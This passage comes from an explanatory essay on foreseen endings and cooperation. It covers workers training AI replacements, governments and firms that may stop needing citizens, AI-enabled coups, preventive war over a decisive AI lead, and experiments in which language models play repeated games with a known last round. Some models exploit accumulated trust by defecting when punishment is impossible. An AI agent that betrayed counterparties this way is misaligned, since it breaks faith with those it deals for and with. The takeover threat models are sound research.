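*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a different order of events. The worker first decides how far to train an AI "twin" that imitates her way of working, and the firm then decides whether to use the twin alone or offer her a contract. The firm cannot see how hard she works, so it pays her only if the result is good.

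A designer will serve as an illustration. Her effort costs her 20 a job. Her work succeeds 80 percent of the time if she makes the effort, and 40 percent of the time if she leaves everything to an untrained twin. Effort raises her chance of being paid by 40 percentage points, so the firm must pay 50 for a success to make it worth her while. She then earns 40 on average and keeps 20 after the cost of effort. What she gains from training the twin depends on what the training improves:

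| Effect of the training | Success with her effort | Success of the twin alone | Her cost of effort | Payment for a success | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 40% | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| The twin helps her do better work | 90% | 40% | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| The twin makes her work easier | 80% | 40% | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| The twin improves mainly on its own | 85% | 60% | 20 | 80 | 48 |

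She loses from the kinds of training that would seem most useful to her, because the firm can then get her to work for less. She wants to train the twin only in the last row. Her effort makes less difference there, so the firm must offer a larger payment to motivate her.

But the firm may drop the designer if her twin does well enough alone. In the last row the firm would spend 68 on average to raise the chance of success from 60 to 85 percent, which pays only if a success is worth at least 272 to it. If a success is worth 200, the designer trains the twin only up to the point where the firm would drop her. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that people doing low-stakes work, such as background illustrations, are most at risk of being replaced, and that people doing high-stakes work can train their twins more freely.

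The analysis so far assumes a worker who looks ahead. In a two-period version, the firm sets the pay before the training, and the worker thinks only about the current period. She trains the twin as much as she can, because training makes a good result more likely and her work lighter. If the firm promised the designer 50 for a success, she would net 22.5 on average by working with the fully trained twin and 30 by leaving the job to it, so she would stop trying. In the next period the firm can make the same comparison and keep the twin without her. A short-sighted worker is most likely to lose her job this way on tasks where training lightens her work soonest.

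The worker's one protection is that her AI twin may get worse without fresh training as customers and products change. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that firms may therefore regret dismissing people too quickly.

### Recorded work as a firm's capital

Most employees never decide to train an AI twin, because the firm trains it on recordings of their calls, screens and documents. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) treats such recordings as capital. A firm used to rent a worker's expertise only while it employed her, but once it has recorded enough of her work, it owns part of that expertise and can use it after she leaves.

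In their model, one firm bargains over pay with several workers in each of two periods. What the workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system. In the second period, the firm can get some output from that system even if a worker leaves, which weakens her bargaining position and lowers her pay. Workers who do not know this reveal everything, and the firm keeps the gain. Workers who do know hold back, which lowers output immediately and makes the system worse. The loss can be large enough to leave even the firm worse off than without AI, in which case it would benefit from being able to commit not to train on its employees' work.

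Gans and Landry note that the obstructing worker they describe need not produce less, and that the two effects on pay may occur in the same firm. Wages could rise while a system is learning and fall afterwards for those who remain.

Cullen and colleagues then ask what would happen if workers owned their recordings. Suppose a system trained on either of two clerks' recordings would be worth 100 to the insurer, and adding the other clerk's would not improve it. If each clerk owns her own recordings, the insurer can refuse either clerk and use the other's, so neither can charge anything. If they own the recordings jointly, the insurer must pay them both to get the system, and with equal bargaining power they would receive 50 between them. Individual ownership gives each clerk a reason to share, but each sale weakens her colleague's bargaining position. Joint ownership avoids that, though the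 model leaves out disputes over how the clerks divide the payment.

In their survey, 70 percent of the workers who had learned about AI training favoured individual ownership, making it the most popular of the three policies. The other two were joint ownership and a ban on using the data.

### What workers say they withhold, and what they do

In early 2025, Cullen, who teaches at Harvard, and her co-authors recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant watched a two-minute video about AI at work. Some were randomly assigned a version explaining that firms can train AI on records of how employees do their jobs.

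People who saw that version scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness to document their work, demonstrate it on camera, accept more monitoring or share work material from private accounts. They were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results show only what people said they would do, and the sample was unusual in that 72 percent said they managed somebody.

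A later version of the experiment offered its 971 participants a 10-dollar bonus for letting others use their past survey answers. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 percent of those who learned about AI training turned the bonus down, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The institute, where Cullen is an associate, presents the result as evidence of what employees will do. It is better evidence than a stated intention, since these people earn real income from taking surveys and AI can imitate that work, but declining 10 dollars is much easier than defying a manager. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question, since a request to use the answers in the 2025 draft produced a gap of only about 3 percent.

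In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026), knowledge workers wrote materials containing their own expertise and then decided whether to authorise other people or AI systems to reuse them. Their decisions for people and for AI systems differed mainly in whether they shared at all, and much less in what they shared. They tended to cite helping others when the user would be a person, and worried about losing control and being replaced when it would be an AI system.

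Neither experiment observed people at their own jobs. The Swedish company accounts and German attendance records did, for workers under notice, but such records would miss most obstruction, because someone who obstructs still turns up and gets the work done. Workers do have plenty of opportunity to obstruct. Gans and Landry cite a further survey by Cullen and her co-authors in which 91 percent of full-time US workers named at least one way to limit the data their employer records. The most common ways involved how people communicate and what they write down.

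### The terms for professional trainers

AI companies can avoid the problem by buying expertise from people who don't work for the firms that will use it. Mercor, an American start-up, pays more than 30,000 contractors, including physicians, physicists and lawyers, to produce training data. It pays them more than 4 million dollars a day in total, a figure that Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) takes from The New York Times. That is roughly 130 dollars a day for each contractor.

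A contractor who trains AI has less reason to withhold her knowledge than an employee does, because she has no long career with the buyer to protect and much of the harm falls on others in her profession. Her work can still end quickly. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that after about a week the model no longer needed her corrections. She has since moved to a sales job.

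Some contracts pay trainers less for the same work as the model improves. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a mathematician describes a platform that advertised 50 dollars an hour but paid 25 for checking other people's questions, which made up half the tasks. If the model answered a question correctly too soon, the person who wrote it got nothing for the time spent.

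The end can also come without warning. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer it calls Katya, who had lost much of her field to AI before she joined a Mercor project. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. When the next offer came, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Here, an uncertain ending led someone who needed the next contract to work harder, at least for a while. This is one person's account, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters.

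### Layoffs blamed on AI, and who must give notice

Employers attributed nearly a quarter of US job cuts in 2026 to AI, according to a report by the staffing company Adecco cited in Trouble Worth Making's *the first worker ai replaced was never hired*. The figure relies on employers' own explanations, and a firm that has lost customers may prefer to blame AI. In a survey of 734 executives published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that companies on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term, with larger firms cutting routine clerical jobs. Neither source includes data on how many of the people who left had trained the system that took over their work.

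General notice laws cover these layoffs as they cover any others. In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. In 2025 New York State added a question to its notice form asking whether automation was a reason. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related job cuts to the Department of Labor. Both measures would improve the statistics without lengthening the notice workers receive.

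A notice period that begins when the employer decides to dismiss a worker also comes too late if she is training her replacement, because by then the system has already been trained. To be useful, notice has to come when the employer starts recording her work. Fewer than half of the workers in the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues had received formal guidelines on what their employer could collect and how it could use the data. Some unions have bargained for stronger protection. In 2023 the American actors' union won contract terms that stop studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

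Telling workers earlier has a drawback for employers, because people in the experiments who learned about the AI training became less willing to share. Early notice may also affect workers the firm plans to keep. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models staff who work one after another, so one person's slacking can lead later workers to slack too. A higher chance that AI will replace a later worker weakens the incentives of everyone earlier in the sequence, because their own slacking then matters less. In this model, replacing the last and best-paid worker saves the most in wages but also reduces the others' effort the most.

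An employer that expects such losses has an incentive to say nothing, as the furniture maker did in the two months before it announced its closure. Gans and Landry's completion payment would remove that incentive if workers trusted that they would receive it. A clerk who will be paid the full value of her job when the system is ready has no reason to hold back, even if she knows the system will replace her.

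## Governments, firms and citizens who expect AI to end their need for one another

Workers who train an AI system have some leverage while their employer still needs what they know. Citizens have leverage over their governments for a similar reason, since governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. Some writers fear that AI will end this need as well. If the parties see that coming, the damage could begin years earlier, as it can when business partners foresee their last order. The argument has three premises:

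1. Governments and firms treat people well partly because they need their work, money and consent.
2. AI may end that need, although people will go on needing governments and firms.
3. Both sides foresee this.

The argument's conclusion is that governments and firms already have less reason for restraint, because good conduct protects a relationship they expect to stop needing. Several writers argue for its first two premises. Few claim that expecting the relationship to end weakens restraint beforehand, and there is no direct evidence that it does.

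### Governments that need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because no state can run without its citizens. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government funded by taxes gains when its people are skilled and productive. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has historically given states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. By contrast, *rentier states*, which are funded mainly by oil revenue or similar income, can act more independently of their citizens.

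AI could make other states more like rentier states. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax would come from their profits, and automated surveillance and weapons would make governments less dependent on police and soldiers who might disobey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more narrowly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power today requires the help of many people, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a long time, governments, firms and citizens would still largely need one another.

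These arguments are about what governments or plotters could do once AI has replaced people, and they don't depend on anyone behaving worse beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues do describe one effect of expecting automation, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When a task becomes a candidate for automation, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which makes automation more likely. But a firm that stops training accountants for this reason has not broken a promise.

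*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI models before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. This assumes that governments are still willing to act. If they already expected to stop needing their citizens and planned around it, they would be reluctant to pass the tax today, and a later government could repeal it anyway.

The comparison with oil states is also weak evidence about foresight, because it shows how governments behave when they already have the money. A closer test would look at the years between the discovery of a large oil field and its first revenue. If expected independence weakens restraint, governments should become less responsive to their citizens during those years.

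### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

Foresight plays a larger part in the theory of war, where the side that expects to lose power may act first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement. They may fail to reach one because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or because a state may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

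In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains how the second difficulty arises when power shifts. A state that is growing stronger can try to placate its rival by promising it a good share of future benefits. But once it is stronger, it may want to take that share back, and it certainly will if the shift is large and fast enough. The rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it.

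Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so all the income from now on is worth 1,000. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning the whole territory, and the war would cost each 100. Next year, one state's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent.

War today is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to the declining state. War next year would be worth only 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100, so from then on the rising state would need to offer it no more than 10 a year. Before then, the rising state can hand over at most this year's entire income of 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 to the declining state, so it attacks.

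Both states would do better if the declining state received 45 a year permanently. That would be worth 450 to it and 550 to the rising state, compared with 400 each from war. But nothing would stop the rising state from cutting the 45 to 10 the next year.

In general, the declining state attacks if

*wp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *w*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *w* is the weight of the future, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the territory's total income. In the example the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 55 percent, the left side would be −0.005 and peace would hold. The same 30-point shift, spread over six years in equal steps, would also leave peace intact, because each year's income could make up for that year's loss of strength.

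### Rivals who expect a decisive lead

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A treaty signed beforehand would do little to constrain a country with that advantage.

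The inequality assumes that the declining state could still gain something by threatening war next year. If its rival had a decisive lead, it could not, so it could count on nothing after this year. Peace would then be worth at most 100 to it and war now would be worth 500 minus the cost, so it would attack if the cost were below 400, or four years of the territory's income. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. But a government that feared for its country's survival would also value what it stood to lose much more highly, which is why Patell and Guest think some might accept the risk.

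Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it were ahead, could reassure its rivals. The usual methods would be much less effective. States normally punish broken promises in their later dealings, but a country with a decisive lead might no longer care about those dealings. Spending money on gestures of goodwill proves little, because an aggressive country would gladly pay to avoid an attack until its lead was secure. Patell and Guest see more promise in having the leading country place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it threatened a rival's survival. This is a very large version of the refundable deposit that Salizzoni and colleagues proposed for repeated games. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from dominating the world, and its holder would have to be beyond the leading country's reach.

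Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure about the danger. They may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. In the example, suppose that next year the rising state either takes everything or goes on sharing the income equally. If the rising state gives up this year's income, the declining state prefers war only if it thinks the chance of losing everything is above one third. A rival that thought each of the three propositions was 60 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at about 22 percent and stay at peace. At 70 percent each, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent and it would attack.

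These calculations describe a mechanism, and no state has yet faced the choice. Miles Brundage, in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), fears that AI progress could leave states only weeks or months to decide whether to strike first. Others expect a smaller shift in power. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon himself argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the winner of the race would not, as the Institute for Law & AI puts it, "rule the world".

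Rendall and colleagues add that an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such disbelief would reduce the danger of war. The newsletter Import AI, summarising RAND Corporation research on preventive attack, likewise concludes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

### How soon the end seems to be coming

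The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

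Multiplying these figures gives a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. That amounts to an ending risk of about 1.6 percent a year until 2039 and 2.6 percent a year from then until 2050. For a party that values next year at 0.95 of this year, and has the workshop's payoffs, the ending risk has these effects:

| Ending risk per year | Weight of the future | Expected loss from cheating once | Immediate gain from cheating |
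|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.93 | 24.8 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 18.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 1.8 | 2 |

With these payoffs, cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.5 on the future, so it survives until the risk of the relationship ending reaches about 47 percent a year. The panel's forecast stays far below that, so on these numbers a government or firm has no reason to change its conduct for decades. Cooperation would fail sooner if a breach offered a larger gain. A party that could gain 20 from a single breach would still cooperate at an annual risk of 2.6 percent, but not at 5 percent.

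The panel's forecast of AI progress may be too slow. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had already recorded 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But general intelligence of this kind would not necessarily end anyone's need for people, since the definition leaves out physical work and a government would still need people to build roads and patrol streets.

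Brundage, by contrast, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who is sure of this and thinks it would end the need for people is close to facing a known last round. Someone who agrees with the median expert faces a small risk that may last a lifetime. Backward induction also requires the ending date to be common knowledge. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. So a shared last round describes the present situation poorly.

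Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Such news could raise the risk that the relationship will end from a few percent to more than half within months, too quickly for anyone to adjust gradually.

### What might still hold people to their commitments

A government or firm that no longer needs people for one purpose may still deal with them for others. A company that has automated its offices may still need its former clerks as customers, and their town's permission to build. If it cheats them as workers, it may lose either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such dependence will protect people for long, because the same incentives weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and losing influence in one can speed its loss in another.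 A government or firm with a decisive lead in AI would stop needing people for all these purposes at once.

Law can also protect people who have lost their bargaining power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the fear of disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Governments already pay pensions to millions who will never work again, but pensioners vote, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue while officials leave most decisions to AI systems and automated policing makes protest ineffective.

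The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog traces political rights to workers' power to stop production and to elites' fear of revolution. If so, people would do best to write their protections into law while they can still strike. Like the declining side in Powell's account of preventive war, they would be using their power early to secure a better future, but peacefully. These protections should depend as little as possible on later goodwill. Shares in AI companies, for example, would pay citizens an income whether or not the government still needed them, as long as the courts protected their ownership. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that major powers could also agree in advance to share resources, and that advanced AI might act as an arbiter both sides trust.

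Some people keep their word without calculating what they will gain, as some players did in the last round of the laboratory games. Officials who no longer need citizens may also keep treating them decently, out of habit or conviction. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such restraint, because decision-makers who keep people involved when AI would be cheaper will lose out to those who replace them.

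## AI models in games whose last round they know

Some people already leave their bargaining to AI agents, which can negotiate contracts, order supplies and settle disputes. When two such agents deal with each other, a foreseen ending may affect them as it does the workshop and its buyer, or it may make no difference. Most of these agents run on a *large language model*, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text.

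Experimenters can have an AI model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma by describing the game in a *prompt*, the text given to the model, and reading its choice from the reply. Each new prompt lists what both players have done so far. The method is cheap. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran nearly 52,000 plays of various games for 1,950 dollars. Unlike a student who plays thirty games in an afternoon, the model usually starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. It therefore can't learn from one game to defect earlier in the next, and any unraveling would have to happen in its reasoning.

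### What the model must know about the end

The backward argument starts from a last round that both players know, so a test must state the number of rounds in the prompt. It also needs a comparison game that is identical except that its end is hidden or random. Without one, an experimenter who sees little cooperation cannot tell whether the model responded to the known ending or would have defected anyway.

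In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected an error in an earlier version of their work. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as the workshop and its buyer, and the players could make each other promises. Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the number of the current round and not how many would follow. The earlier version still compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for players who know when the game will end, a comparison that Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew.

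The researchers also found a fault in their records. Some models used up the reply length limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, and the software recorded each empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 78 percent of the choices credited to one model, Kimi K2. In the original records, cooperation appeared to decline to 76 percent as the games went on, which readers could easily have mistaken for an endgame effect. Among genuine replies, cooperation was 94.5 percent in the first two rounds and still 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

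### Ten rounds with the end announced

Affonso's prompts did include the end. Each one gave the total of ten rounds and the number of the current round, and used neutral letters for the two options so that the word "defect" could not influence the choice. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on ten games of cooperation, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. That produced 7,668 ten-round sequences. The share of cooperative choices in some of the models was as follows:

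| Model | Developer | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

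Gemini 3 Pro played 61 of these games. It cooperated in the ninth round of 33 of them and in the tenth round of none. Chance cannot plausibly explain this drop, and neither can retaliation, because the opponents had no reason to all turn hostile in round nine. The experiment did not include games with a hidden end, but that omission hardly matters for this model.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, and most of its defections there were probably retaliation for the opponent's defection in the ninth. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 percent of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time when its opponent had just defected. If opponents cooperated in about 59 percent of the ninth rounds, those two rates alone would produce the 57 percent in the tenth. On this reading, Opus 4.6 follows something close to Tit for Tat and treats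 the tenth round like any other.

With the standard payoffs, that loses it 2 points against the Tit for Tat program, because the best reply is to defect only in the tenth round, as Gemini 3 Pro does. The leading models in Affonso's experiment played only against fixed programs, such as Tit for Tat, the grim strategy and constant defection, and played each program once in each game. A program that only copies the last move will not defect early because the end is near, so a model gains nothing by trying to defect before it does. The results for these models are therefore evidence about last-round defection but give almost no evidence about unraveling.

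Sixteen mostly smaller models also played each other and copies of themselves. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated at a moderate rate until its cooperation dropped sharply at the end. Another model or a copy of itself might well foresee the last round, yet Gemini 3 Flash still did not start defecting much earlier.

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. A player who has followed the backward argument to its conclusion does the same, but so does a player who defects in every game whatever its length. In its written reasons, GPT-5 Nano mentioned "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus 4.6 did, and "optimal" more than twice as often, which fits either explanation. Hiding the end of the game would have been most useful for this model, because it could have helped tell the two explanations apart.

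The percentages combine results from ten games that do not all have the same incentives. One game, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded, is not a prisoner's dilemma. Combining the games makes the exact rates harder to interpret, but it is very unlikely to explain the contrast between 0 and 57 percent, since both models played the same ten games.

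### Two descriptions of the same game

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models the experiment that Dal Bó had run with students and dice in Los Angeles. They kept his payoffs and followed his instructions closely, down to telling each model that it was an undergraduate there. Some games again had a fixed length, and others had a random end and the same average length. Copies of all six models played one another, and cooperated at these rates:

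| Player | Exactly one round | No chance of another round | Exactly four rounds | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó's students | 10% | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 21% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The first two columns describe the same game, because a game with no chance of a second round lasts exactly one round. The students behaved almost identically under both descriptions, but Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 choices under one and in all 32 under the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompted some models to cooperate even when there would be no second round.

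The models' cooperation also changed little with the chance of another round. With these payoffs, steady cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.54 on the future, so a three-quarters chance of another round is enough and a one-half chance is not. The students' cooperation rose from 27 percent at the one-half chance to 38 percent at the three-quarters chance, while the models' average stayed at 38 percent.

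On average, the models in the table cooperated more when the end was random, but the two Claude models account for nearly all of that difference. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated somewhat more in four-round games with a fixed end than in games of the same average length with a random end. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are *reasoning models* that work through a problem at length before they answer, defected almost every time in every condition. Zheng and colleagues report only one rate for each condition, so their results don't show whether the models that cooperated stopped in the last round.

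*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) isolated the effect of a known last round. It tested Qwen 2.5, a family of Chinese models with between half a billion and 32 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Four copies of a model played a public goods game in which each received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. One version lasted ten rounds. In another, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to the next.

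If all four players gave all 20 of their tokens, each would earn 32 a round. A player who kept its tokens while the others gave would earn 44 once, then 20 a round if the others stopped giving too. Full giving therefore requires a weight of at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5 on the future. The weight in the random game is 0.8, so cooperation can be an equilibrium there, even though that game lasts five rounds on average and the fixed one lasts ten.

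The largest Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters and had the usual training to follow instructions, gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more per round when the end was random. The smaller models gave the same either way. This suggests that the largest model took possible future rounds into account. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt, it still gave its usual amount, except at one setting of the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Teo treats that exception as noise.

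Teo concludes that the model associates open-ended games with cooperation and fixed-length games with less of it, and does not work out what follows from being in a particular round. This fits the way Claude 3.5 responded differently to "one round" and "no chance of another". However, Teo's prompts asked for only a number, so the models had little chance to show any reasoning, whereas Affonso's models explained their choices as they made them. The Qwen models may have failed to notice the last round as much because of the answer format as because of their size.

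### A rising chance that each round is the last

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the risk that the game would end after each round and told the models that risk. They ran Axelrod-style tournaments with ten fixed strategies and two language models, and gave players that scored well more copies in the next phase. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation needs at least a 0.5 chance of another round. Two of the three ending risks they used leave that chance above 0.5, and the third puts it far below.

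| Chance that a round is the last | Weight of the future | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. When each round has a 75 percent chance of being the last, a player can expect only a third of a further round, so cheating gains 2 points now and loses about 0.7 later. Gemini's copies grew from 2 to 16 in a population of 24. GPT-4o mini did the opposite and died out before the third phase. In one written explanation, it acknowledged the 75 percent chance that the game would end but decided to cooperate anyway because this "could foster trust".

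Because both models had to explain every move, Payne and Alloui-Cros could check whether they mentioned the ending. In a sample of moves from the tournament with the 75 percent risk, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In the tournament with the 25 percent risk, Gemini cooperated in 63 percent of the moves where it mentioned the ending and in 82 percent of those where it did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the reasoning drives the choice, but a model can also write an explanation for a choice it would have made anyway. They also ran each tournament only once. Repetition would be unlikely to overturn the extreme result at the highest risk, but the small difference between 85 and 77 percent could easily be due to chance in which players met.

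No player in these tournaments knew which round was the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a known end with an open one in a game where partners never meet twice. In each round, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to give another agent a larger benefit. Since the recipient can never repay the donor, cooperation makes sense only if other agents learn about it. In the version with gossip, the recipient posts a comment about the donor that everyone can read.

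When the agents believed that the game would go on indefinitely, gossip led the reasoning models to cooperate. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from no cooperation to 100 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini from none to 98 percent. When the last round was known, the reasoning models mostly did not cooperate, with or without gossip, though some ordinary chat models still did.

This is the closest these experiments come to complete unraveling. The reasoning models stopped cooperating before the last round, even though gossip could still have damaged their reputation in those earlier rounds. The backward argument predicts this, since gossip cannot hurt a donor in the last round. But Zhu and colleagues' system can also give its agents a statement of what game theory predicts, which they found helped some of the weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation. A model that defects after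 reading this statement may not have worked out the answer itself.

(The open-ended game had an end as well, of course. Each agent in fact made only four decisions as a donor. What differed was what the agents believed.)

### Recall, calculation or trained cooperation

Three things could produce these results. A model may recall what textbooks recommend for such games. It may calculate, from the payoffs and the number of rounds left, what would earn it the most. Or its developer may have trained it to cooperate, so that the ending has little effect on its choices, however well it understands the game.

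Recall is a plausible explanation because the prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games. Affonso used its best-known payoffs, as did Payne and Alloui-Cros, and Zheng and colleagues used instructions from an experiment published in 2005. Any large model has been trained on text saying that one should defect in the last round and that people cooperate in open-ended games. Claude 3.5's jump from 38 to 100 percent is what one would expect if the model reacted to familiar phrases, since calculation would have led it to treat the two descriptions alike.

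Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall cannot have helped their models much, because random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it impossible to look up the winning strategy. Their argument is good for the exact sequence of moves but weak for the collapse in cooperation at the 75 percent ending risk, since a model could easily have memorised the rule "defect when the game is nearly over".

Some models change their behaviour when the rewards change, which is evidence that they calculate. Zhu and colleagues also varied how much their agents valued later rewards, and cooperation generally rose with the weight given to the future, especially among the reasoning models. But a model can calculate its best move without using backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's single defection in round ten takes only one step of reasoning, noticing that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Backward induction would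 have led it to defect in round nine as well, and eventually in every round back to the first. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players build up trust and then exploit it. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the model cooperates while doing so benefits it and defects when it can't be punished.

Training that encourages cooperation would explain why GPT-4o mini kept trusting strangers in games that were almost certain to end, and why the newer Claude models cooperated in the last round. After a model has learned from raw text, its developer trains it further to answer helpfully and follow instructions. Teo compared Qwen models before and after this step and found that it increased their first-round gifts more than any other setting he varied. Affonso found that Anthropic's models mentioned fairness and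 mutual benefit two or three times as often as other developers' models, even in the final round, and he suspects that their training made cooperation a goal in itself. He adds that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 61 to 32 percent suggests that the developer's training is not the whole explanation.

The explanations can all be right about different models, or even about the same one. Some fairly simple experiments would separate them.

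A follow-up experiment could first change the payoffs. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player should stop cooperating once the risk of the game ending passes 50 percent. If cheating a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, so the player should cooperate until the ending risk passes 67 percent. A model that calculates from the payoffs would shift its breaking point to match. If a model has learned only that short games call for defection, its breaking point should stay the same, and a model trained to cooperate might not have one at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested one set of payoffs at three risks, so their results show only that Gemini's breaking point lies between 25 and 75 percent.

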